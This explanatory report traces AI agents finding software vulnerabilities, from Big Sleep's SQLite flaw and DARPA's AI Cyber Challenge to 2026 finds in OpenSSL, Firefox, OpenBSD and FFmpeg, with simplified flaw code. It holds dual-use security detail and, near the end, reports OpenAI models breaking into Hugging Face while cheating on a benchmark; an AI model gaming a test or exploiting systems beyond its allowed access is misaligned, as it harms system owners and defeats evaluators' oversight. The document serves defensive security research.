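SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero, but uses −1 for the row identifier, or rowid. If a query sets a condition on the rowid, `iCol` becomes −2, and the last line writes to memory before the start of the array. In the team's tests, this overwrote part of the pointer `pConstraint`, which the program uses in the next pass of the loop, so an attacker could probably have exploited the flaw. The agent had a debug build, in which the `assert` line stops the program when its condition fails. SQLite's developers had written the rule that the code broke into that line, which served as the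 agent's oracle.

The original change led the agent to the right part of SQLite, but the flaw was a different mistake in another function, and the agent's hypothesis was vague until the crash. Human researchers often find flaws this way too. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

Google Project Zero believed this to be the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. A fuzzer had found the OpenSSL flaw a few weeks earlier, using a harness written by the model in Google's other system. Team Atlanta had also found a flaw in SQLite earlier in 2024, during DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, but it was a null-pointer error, which Google's team considered less serious.

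SQLite's existing fuzzing had missed the flaw mainly because of its setup. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out `generate_series`, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the mistake. To test whether a fuzzer could find it, the team ran AFL for 150 hours of processor time on the same program as the agent, with starting inputs that included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL did not find the flaw, and adding the words to its dictionary did not help much. The fuzzer seemed to need a starting input very close to the one that crashes, because coverage was a poor guide, as it is for the multiplication in `read_records`.

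This is only modest evidence that agents can find flaws that fuzzers can't. AFL is poorly suited to SQL and other strict formats, and its 150 hours of fuzzing amount to about six days on one processor core. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep was at that time. It did not publish how many changes the agent had examined without finding a flaw, so the success rate is unknown.

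### Big Sleep's later record

In July 2025 Google announced another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, in which a query could have more aggregate terms (such as sums and counts) than available columns, which corrupted memory. According to Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, only attackers had known of the flaw. Google's threat-intelligence staff had picked up signs of a coming attack, and Big Sleep found the flaw in time to prevent it. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed that no AI agent had directly foiled an exploit before. The claim is hard to assess because, as SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported, Google refused to give technical details, and it remained unclear what the staff had told the agent. With a good enough clue, the agent's search would have been even narrower than the first one.

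In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source software, including FFmpeg and ImageMagick, as Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported. By late that year Big Sleep's public tracker listed more than 70, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*. The tracker shows that the agent could repeat its success, but not how many runs failed or how thoroughly people checked the findings before reporting them.

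Some of the flaws mattered little in practice, but volunteers still had to deal with them. One, described by It's FOSS, was in FFmpeg's code for a video format used by a 1995 Star Wars game. In August 2025, FFmpeg maintainer Michael (2025) wrote in *fuzzer and security issues* that the steady stream of security issues, which now included Big Sleep's, was one reason version 8.0 was delayed.

### Heelan's hundred runs

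The security researcher Sean Heelan used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to find a previously unknown flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, describes sending the model code from ksmbd and reading its responses. The model had no tools to open other files or run anything, so strictly speaking it was not an agent.

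Heelan had already found one flaw in ksmbd by hand, CVE-2025-37778, and used it as a test. It occurs when a client that is already logged in authenticates again using Kerberos, a system for proving identity on a network:

```c
if (sess->state == SMB2_SESSION_VALID)
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);         /* frees the user's record */

retval = ksmbd_krb5_authenticate(...);   /* may not replace it */
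if (retval)
    return -EINVAL;                      /* the old pointer remains */
```

If authentication fails, `sess->user` still points to the freed record, and other code can use it. A fuzzer would have had trouble reaching this state. Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025), which describes a later effort to fuzz the same server, calls valid Kerberos authentication impractical to implement for fuzzing.

To find the flaw, o3 had to work out how a client could reach this code while logged in, how authentication could fail to replace the record, and where else the server used the record. Heelan supplied about 3,300 lines of code: the handler for a login request, the functions it calls to a depth of three, and the code that sets up and closes connections. In the prompt, he explained what ksmbd does, asked for use-after-free flaws, and told the model that no report was better than a false one.

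In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times. Heelan also counted 66 runs that reported no flaw and 28 false reports. The three figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

Heelan then included the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and ran o3 another 100 times. It found the Kerberos flaw in only one of those runs, but its other reports included a flaw Heelan had not known about, CVE-2025-37899. Two connections can share one session in ksmbd. When a client logs off on one of them, the server waits for that connection's requests to finish and then frees the user's record, even though a request on the other connection may still be using it. Kernel developers fixed the flaw, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, links to the fixes in its CVE entry.

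By the standard of the 2023 tests, o3 was still unreliable because its answer changed from run to run. An unreliable model can still be useful in a search if someone can recognize the one correct report. Heelan had to do this himself because o3 could not produce a crash to support its claims. He put the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50. If each false report took 20 minutes to dismiss, an expert would spend nearly 17 hours to find one flaw.

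Heelan's expertise had also narrowed the search. The first experiment used a depth of three, exactly what the known flaw required. The new flaw was also a use-after-free, the kind the prompt had asked for, and involved the same user record. An automated system searching the whole kernel would have to choose which code to examine and which kinds of flaw to look for without that knowledge.

Heelan had proposed fixing the Kerberos flaw by clearing the pointer immediately after freeing the record. The new report showed that this was not enough. The logoff code already did it and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the pointer between the two steps. Heelan went back through o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that some recommended the same inadequate fix, while others identified the problem with it. In theory, o3 could have led to a better fix from the start, but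 Heelan doubted that anyone would have read so many reports, most of them false, carefully enough to notice.

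## 2023 to 2025: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Heelan chose which code to show o3 and checked every report by hand. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems had to find flaws, prove them and patch them with no human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final after a semifinal in August 2024.

The scored round of the final began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems could use the internet only to reach those models and to download what they needed to build the software.

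### The tasks and the scoring

The organizers planted flaws in open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz could already build and test. Zhang and colleagues report that the 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects and contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves, basing them on old ones, so that no language model could have seen them in training.

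In 16 of the tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours to search. In the other 32, the systems received a code change and had six hours to look only for flaws that the change had introduced.

To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of concept that made the program fail when run through one of the project's harnesses. A proof of concept earned up to two points, and a working patch earned up to six. A submission's value fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a proof of concept submitted three hours into a six-hour task earned 1.5 points. Systems could also earn points for judging static analyzer reports and for correctly linking their findings about the same flaw.

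Under DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025), the organizers multiplied a team's total for each task by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of the team's submissions for that task that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6%, and at 25% about 32%. Duplicate proofs of concept did not count as errors, so all seven systems submitted each new one immediately. Duplicate patches did count, which made patching riskier.

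### Two routes to a proof of concept

Two of the seven teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzers to trigger flaws and used language models mainly to write seeds. The other five also had models look for a flaw in the code and then write an input to trigger it.

In the direct method, models and static analyzers such as CodeQL usually began by compiling a list of possible flaws together. After some filtering, an agent tried to trigger each remaining flaw. It could read the source code, and in some systems it could see which code an input reached or use a debugger. Three teams split this work between two agents. The first wrote an input that reached the suspicious line, and the second altered the input to trigger the flaw. For `read_records`, the first agent would complete the handshake and the second would raise `count` until the multiplication wrapped.

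Five teams passed their agents' inputs, including failed ones, to the fuzzers. For example, if an agent's input completes the handshake but announces too few records to cause an overflow, a fuzzer that starts from it only has to change the rest of the message. Three teams also passed the fuzzers' results to the agents. The agents could see which code the fuzzers had not reached, and could continue working on inputs that had reached a suspicious line without causing a crash.

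### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Atlantis combined many independent methods. It ran three systems for finding flaws: one for C, one for Java and one for both. Separate groups built them to share as little as possible, because Team Atlanta wanted the others to keep working if one failed. The C system compiled each program in several special ways to suit its fuzzers, which was risky on an unfamiliar project. The multi-language system avoided this special compilation and used language models more heavily. In the incomplete logs that Kim and colleagues analyzed, it produced 71% of the 118 proofs of concept that passed the organizers' checks.

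Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, built Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used a language model only where ordinary tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models and used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. These models wrote inputs for the fuzzers, and an agent tried to trigger flaws directly, without first compiling a list of candidates. Buttercup's models read 12.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three times as many as Atlantis's.

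RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, gave its agents the most freedom and was organized around a list of possible flaws. Some of these came from Infer, a static analyzer made by Meta. Theori (2025) put its false-positive rate in this system at around 99.9%. Language models added more possible flaws by reading single functions or several related files at once.

RoboDuck then filtered the list in two steps. First, a model answered "likely" or "unlikely" for each report, and the system used the probability of each answer as a score. This cost about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent then investigated at most the top fifth, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, the two steps would cost about $1,010, while sending every report to the agent would cost $5,000. However, the agent never investigates a real flaw that scores below the top fifth.

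To trigger a flaw, RoboDuck first wrote what Theori calls an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the bytes a harness expects. For `read_records`, these values could be the number of records and their contents. An agent tested the encoder by passing in a known value and checking in a debugger that it arrived in the right variable. The system could then reuse the encoder for every possible flaw it tested through the same harness. Three models worked on each flaw in parallel, and the system stopped the other two as soon as one caused a crash.

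Zhang and colleagues found that four teams besides Theori had models write triggering inputs directly, although Theori wrote that no other team did. Fuzzing Brain, a team led from Texas A&M University, seems to have relied on this method most. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which is based on interviews with the teams, reports that about 90% of Fuzzing Brain's proofs of concept came directly from models.

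### The results

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70, so some accounts put the share at 77%. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws, or 22, according to DARPA (2024).

The rise from 37% to 86% overstates how much the systems improved. The tasks were different, and teams in the semifinal had to do a lot of engineering to adapt their systems to each project. The final used the standard OSS-Fuzz format, which made that work unnecessary. The 86% also combines the findings of seven systems, and no single system proved more than 43 flaws.

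The points and spending in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of flaws proved come from Kim and colleagues. Those numbers include some real flaws as well as planted ones. For example, Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that six of the 28 flaws proved by their system were zero-days.

| System | Final score | Points for proofs of concept | Flaws proved | Spent on models | Total spent |
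|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 79.6 | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 52.4 | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 54.3 | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain (Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 52.3 | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 47.8 | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 70.1 | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
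| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1.5 | 1 | $600 | $7,800 |

Atlantis earned only a fifth of its points from proofs of concept and nearly all the rest from patches and from linking its findings. BugBuster came second at finding flaws but finished sixth overall, and it lost most of its points for patches because of a mistake in its submission code. It relied mainly on fuzzing and proved only two fewer flaws than Atlantis, while spending about 4% as much on language models.

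The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and every team found at least one. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, using the contest's database.

DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task was for each successful result, which could be a proof of concept, a patch, a judgment on a report or a set of linked findings, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Each team could produce several such results from one flaw, so the figure is not the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. That includes the cost of patching and of several teams finding the same flaw.

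The systems did less well at judging other tools' reports. The organizers sent them 13 static-analysis reports, 8 true and 5 false. BugBuster judged 10 correctly and Artiphishell 9, but a system that called every report true would have been right about 8.

### What an ordinary fuzzer could find

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the harnesses that could reach them. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the test three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often took structured documents such as XML as input, and their seed inputs were worse than those for the C programs. Several of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

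The competing systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of them were in tasks that supplied a code change, which narrowed the search, much as recent changes to SQLite had for Big Sleep. Some flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form. Others could be reached only through a step such as zlib compression.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the discovery of most of these 22 flaws to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in any other way. This is plausible, but they did not test it by switching off parts of the systems. They also acknowledge that a longer run, a different fuzzer or the teams' own seeds might have found more flaws without a model.

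Seven planted flaws escaped both the fuzzer and all seven systems. Two in curl, a program for transferring data, required an input that had gone through several cryptographic steps, such as AES encryption combined with Base64 encoding. A model that works through these steps as text can make a small error at each one. Running the calculation as code and checking the result might have helped.

One of the harnesses for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, could reach six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. The hangs looked so similar that the systems treated different flaws as duplicates. After finding an easy hang, the fuzzer also kept hitting it and could not reach the code beyond. A system could have temporarily patched the easy flaw and continued fuzzing, but none tried.

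### System failures and the ranking

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the gap in scores came from whether the systems kept running. The organizers released the tasks in seven phases. Buttercup stopped making progress after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth, likely because of a Wireshark task with 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, which could fill a system's disks. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of concept for one flaw, and then its main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered.

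Atlantis did nothing on the tasks from POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, although its logs showed that it was still running. It also skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid changing the harnesses. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that this rule would have blocked all patching in the final test, because the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in every project's name.

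Some systems threw away correct results. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run of an input. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but systems that ran it only once discarded it. The video decoder dav1d had a signed integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer doesn't detect. Several teams had included a sanitizer that does, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

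Atlantis gained most of its lead from the third phase onward, when some of its strongest rivals had stopped working. Many of the flaws in those phases were easy for an ordinary fuzzer to find, because the organizers had meant them to test patching and how systems handled duplicates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

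The order of second and third place also depended on strategy. RoboDuck lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third, 8.7 points behind Buttercup. Only 32% of RoboDuck's patches were correct, mostly because it submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks.

The ranking is therefore weak evidence that one technique is better than another. A high score shows that a system's methods worked on these tasks, but a low score may be due to a problem such as a full disk rather than weak methods. Several leading contributors to the study were members of Team Atlanta. Their conclusion is more credible because it attributes less of their team's win to its techniques.

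### Planted flaws and ready-made harnesses

Planting flaws let the organizers measure recall, since they knew how many there were. But they could use only flaws that an existing harness could reach and an automatic check could detect. The final included five tasks without harnesses, one of them in OpenSSL, but the organizers did not score them.

The checks also covered errors unrelated to memory, such as command injection and path traversal, which tools for Java can detect by watching calls to dangerous functions. Logic errors with no such check, like the exposed invoice in the first section, would have earned no points.

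Planted flaws can also be easier to spot than real ones. Some were backdoors the organizers had labelled with the word "flag". Code changes with planted flaws altered between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those without any altered from 3,200 to more than a million. A short change written to introduce a flaw is a much better clue than months of ordinary development. The 86% is therefore a poor guide to what share of flaws the systems would find in real software. The 18 or 25 unplanned flaws they found are better evidence that the systems can find real ones, though nobody knows how many they missed.

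### Making the winning system usable

All seven teams published their code, but most of the systems depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers shut down afterwards. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes all seven systems as largely unusable outside their original teams. That is too harsh on Buttercup, since on the day of the results Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version for an ordinary laptop.

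OSS-CRS is a framework for running such systems on one machine and combining parts of them. It handles the work that every team had programmed separately, such as building the target program, limiting spending on models and passing inputs from one system to another. Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis's three flaw-finding systems into it, and each took between one and a little over four working days. They left out the concolic engines, which had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

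They then ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, which ranged from 3,000 to 1.96 million lines of code. Each project got 16 processor cores for up to 24 hours and at most $50 for language models. Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three high-severity ones. When the researchers published their results, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed another, and not yet responded to the other six reports.

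The model budget was at most $40 per bug, not counting the cost of the machine. Some of the projects had been fuzzed heavily for years, but others were new to OSS-Fuzz, so an ordinary fuzzer might have found some of these bugs too. The framework also needs at least one harness per project, which someone has to write if OSS-Fuzz doesn't already cover the project.

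## 2026: agents find flaws in OpenSSL, Firefox, OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Team Atlanta needed more than 20 virtual machines and three flaw-finding systems to win DARPA's contest. In 2026 researchers began to find serious flaws with much simpler designs, in some cases a single agent given a one-paragraph request. Their targets included some of the most heavily reviewed and fuzzed software in the world.

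### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, said its analyzer had found all twelve in a search that began in August 2025. It also said it had found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).

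OpenSSL's own advisories support most of this. *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE researchers with finding all twelve flaws, one of them jointly with an outside researcher. It also credits them with helping to write five of the fixes. But the advisories don't mention AI, and AISLE is the only source for how much of the work its analyzer did alone. AISLE's announcement doesn't explain how the analyzer works or say how many of the analyzer's reports were wrong.

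OpenSSL rated one flaw as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, was in code that reads encrypted messages such as secure email. Each message carries a value that the cipher needs to start, and OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. A value that was too long overflowed the buffer before OpenSSL checked that the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no key. According to heise online's *OpenSSL*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw critical, at 9.8 out of 10.

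CVE-2025-69419, a low-severity flaw, combines several small mistakes. A function that converts a name from one text encoding to another should tell a helper how much room is left in the output buffer, but it passes the number of remaining input bytes instead. Some characters take two bytes in the input and three in the output, so the helper can run out of room and return −1 to signal failure. The function adds that −1 to the output length without checking it. The length can then become negative, in which case the function writes the zero byte that ends the text in front of the buffer.

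Two other flaws involve no misuse of memory, so AddressSanitizer would not have reported them. With some algorithms, OpenSSL's command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file but reported success. In one encryption mode, certain programs could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted.

AISLE wrote that some of the problems dated back to 1998. OpenSSL's advisories confirm that three of the low-severity flaws go back at least to version 1.0.2, but the high-severity one affects only version 3.0 and later.

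### Two weeks on Firefox

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Before the release, Anthropic gave the model Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions, and it found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the model studied past fixes to find similar mistakes that remained, recognized risky patterns, and sometimes analyzed a piece of code well enough to work out which input would break it.

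Its work on Firefox is easier to check, because Mozilla, which makes the browser, judged the results. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first had Opus 4.6 look for known flaws in old versions of Firefox. It found many, but its training data might have included descriptions of them, so the researchers moved to the current version, starting with the engine that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.

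After twenty minutes the agent reported a use-after-free, which three Anthropic researchers confirmed. By the time they had filed their report, the agent had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security. In two weeks the agent found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. The effort covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports.

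In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later described all 112 reports as true positives, although Ben Asher and colleagues had written that some turned out not to matter for security. Both statements can be correct if any real bug counts as a true positive. About one in five reports was a true positive if only vulnerabilities count.

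### The scaffold for Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. It offered the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws with the same simple scaffold they had used for earlier models.

The scaffold starts a container, an isolated environment without internet access that holds the program and its source code. Inside, it runs Claude Code with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks the model to find a vulnerability. The agent works in a loop like Naptime's, and can also add debugging code to the program. It stops when it either reports that it found nothing or writes a report with a proof of concept.

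Many agents with the same request would keep finding the same flaws, so the scaffold has each agent focus on a different file. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, and the scaffold assigns the highest-rated files first. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses data from the internet or checks users' passwords might get a 5. Heelan had chosen by hand which code to show o3.

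Finally, another agent judges whether each reported flaw is real and interesting. This step removes flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

Anthropic also compares its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic grades the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where an attacker could take full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully patched programs.

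The number of crashes roughly doubled, but the larger change was in the severity of the worst ones. Mythos Preview still caused no crash in more than 90% of its runs, though many of the entry points in those runs may have had no flaw to find. These figures come from an internal test, and Anthropic is the only source for them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and attributed the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

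Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview. Counting CVEs can't confirm that total, because Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found internally under a single CVE number. It now publishes a separate advisory for each, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

### A crash in OpenBSD after 27 years

OpenBSD is an operating system, often used in firewalls, whose developers put security first. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges those that have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added an option called SACK, which lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes so the sender can resend only what is missing.

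The sender keeps a list of holes, which are ranges it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. Suppose it has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When the receiver acknowledges another range, OpenBSD deletes or shrinks the holes that the range covers. If the range starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a new gap in front of it, and OpenBSD adds a hole to the end of the list. In simplified form:

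```c
#define BEFORE(a, b)  ((int)((a) - (b)) < 0)

/* at this point the list has at least one hole */
if (BEFORE(highest_sent, range.end))
    return;                            /* range.start gets no such check */

last = delete_covered_holes(range);    /* NULL if no hole is left */

if (BEFORE(highest_acked, range.start))
    last->next = new_hole;
```

The missing check on `range.start` is usually harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. The last line is dangerous if the list has just become empty, because `last` is then a null pointer. But it seems impossible to reach that line with an empty list, because the same range would have to start at or before byte 11 to delete the only hole and after byte 20 to add a new one.

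An overflow makes both conditions true at once. TCP's 32-bit sequence numbers wrap around to zero, so OpenBSD compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works only if the numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as they always are in legitimate traffic.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, where the computer reads any result from 128 to 255 as negative. If a range starts at 146, subtracting 11 gives 135, which the computer reads as −121, so 146 appears to come before 11. Subtracting 146 from 20 gives −126, so 146 also appears to come after 20. OpenBSD deletes the only hole, tries to attach a new one to it and crashes. An attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections.

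The conditions suggest why fuzzers missed the flaw. A harness has to keep a connection open and leave exactly one hole in the list. The range has to start in a narrow band about 2³¹ away from the real data, and its end has to cover the hole. If the hole starts 10,000 bytes before the highest acknowledged byte, a random 32-bit number falls in that band about once in 430,000 tries. Coverage counters don't help, because ordinary traffic already runs the code that deletes holes and the code that adds them, though never in this combination.

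Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. This flaw was the most serious of their several dozen findings.

### A slice number in FFmpeg that means "nobody"

FFmpeg decodes video for a large share of the services that handle it, and researchers have written whole papers on fuzzing such libraries. The flaw that Mythos Preview found is in its decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups runs of blocks into slices. To smooth the edge of a block, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice owns each position:

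```c
uint16_t slice_table[SIZE];            /* 16 bits per entry */
int slice_num;                         /* 32 bits, no upper limit */

memset(slice_table, -1, sizeof slice_table);   /* -1 for "no slice yet" */

if (slice_table[left] == slice_num)
    /* use the block on the left */
```

The call to `memset` sets every bit of the table to 1, so each 16-bit entry starts as 65,535. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so slice numbers never come near that value. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last is number 65,535. When the decoder reaches a block in that slice with nothing to its left, it compares 65,535 with 65,535, treats the missing neighbour as present, and writes outside the buffer.

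The marker value dates from 2003, when FFmpeg gained its H.264 decoder, and a 2010 reorganization of the code turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the vulnerability critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would struggle to do more than crash the program.

A fuzzer that starts from ordinary video would have to increase the number of slices in one frame from a few to tens of thousands. AFL's limit of one megabyte per input leaves at most 16 bytes for each of the 65,536 slices. Coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward a higher slice count, just as it doesn't guide it toward a higher `count` in `read_records`. Someone reading the code needs only to notice that one number has 16 bits and the other has 32, and then ask what happens when the 32-bit number gets too large to fit in 16 bits.

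Several hundred runs on FFmpeg found other flaws, and version 8.1 fixed three of them. The search probably missed some. In August 2026 AISLE announced six more high-severity and critical flaws in FFmpeg, including a 19-year-old stack overflow that was already in the code when Mythos Preview examined it. Anthropic had not yet published most of the model's findings, which may have included the overflow.

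### Checking the claims

OpenBSD and FFmpeg are open source, so anyone can inspect the old code and the fixes. But outsiders can't verify Anthropic's statement that the agents worked without help after the first prompt. In April they also couldn't judge its claim of several thousand other serious flaws, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws found and publishing the rest would have helped attackers.

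For some of the unpublished flaws, Carlini and colleagues posted SHA-3 hashes of their reports. A SHA-3 hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code or write a different document with the same code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had that document in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hashed document could be empty.

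Anthropic also hired security contractors to review reports. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. The estimate of thousands of serious flaws assumes that the unreviewed reports are as accurate as the reviewed ones. By October 2026, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

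InfoQ (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct.

There is less agreement on whether such finds require a restricted model. In an article published by APNIC (2026), the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a researcher reported replicating Anthropic's finds with commercial models and a specialized workflow, and gave the workflow much of the credit. Finding an announced flaw again is easier than finding a new one, since the researcher at least knows which program to search. AISLE's results are stronger evidence that the workflow matters. In September 2026 it announced six new CVEs in curl and said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none there. Anthropic's comparison on OSS-Fuzz is evidence that the model matters too.

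### From the summer to December 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (27 October 2026) describes an unreleased internal model's work on browsers and operating systems. Anthropic said it had reported 62 Chrome flaws that received CVEs, all high-severity or critical, and that Google had fixed them by Chrome 156. Thirteen of them let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The flaws described in detail include memory corruption in Chrome's JavaScript engine, a race condition in its storage code and a use-after-free in a sign-in feature.

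The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) compared these claims with public records. In its release notes, Google credits an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for specific fixes, but not all 62. Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude. The public record of the Windows flaw does not list who found it, and The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix. Anthropic wrote that the model needed little human involvement but did not list what people did at each step.

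Other companies' models also found unknown flaws. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

Also in July, AISLE announced eight CVEs in the database programs MySQL, MariaDB and PostgreSQL, and said its system had found them autonomously.

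The evidence from Microsoft is less direct. In *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday*, Ullrich (2026) counted 204 vulnerabilities in that month's patches, plus 360 in Chromium that Microsoft fixed in its Edge browser. Ullrich saw the effect of AI tools in the Chromium figure, but the count doesn't show which tools found the flaws.

### The rise in published CVEs

Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical CVEs that 21 large vendors and open-source projects published each month. The count was about 1,550 in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly count before the announcement of Mythos Preview, which was about 490. In July it reached about 2,500. Epoch AI first put the June increase at more than 3.5 times, but later severity ratings raised the earlier record.

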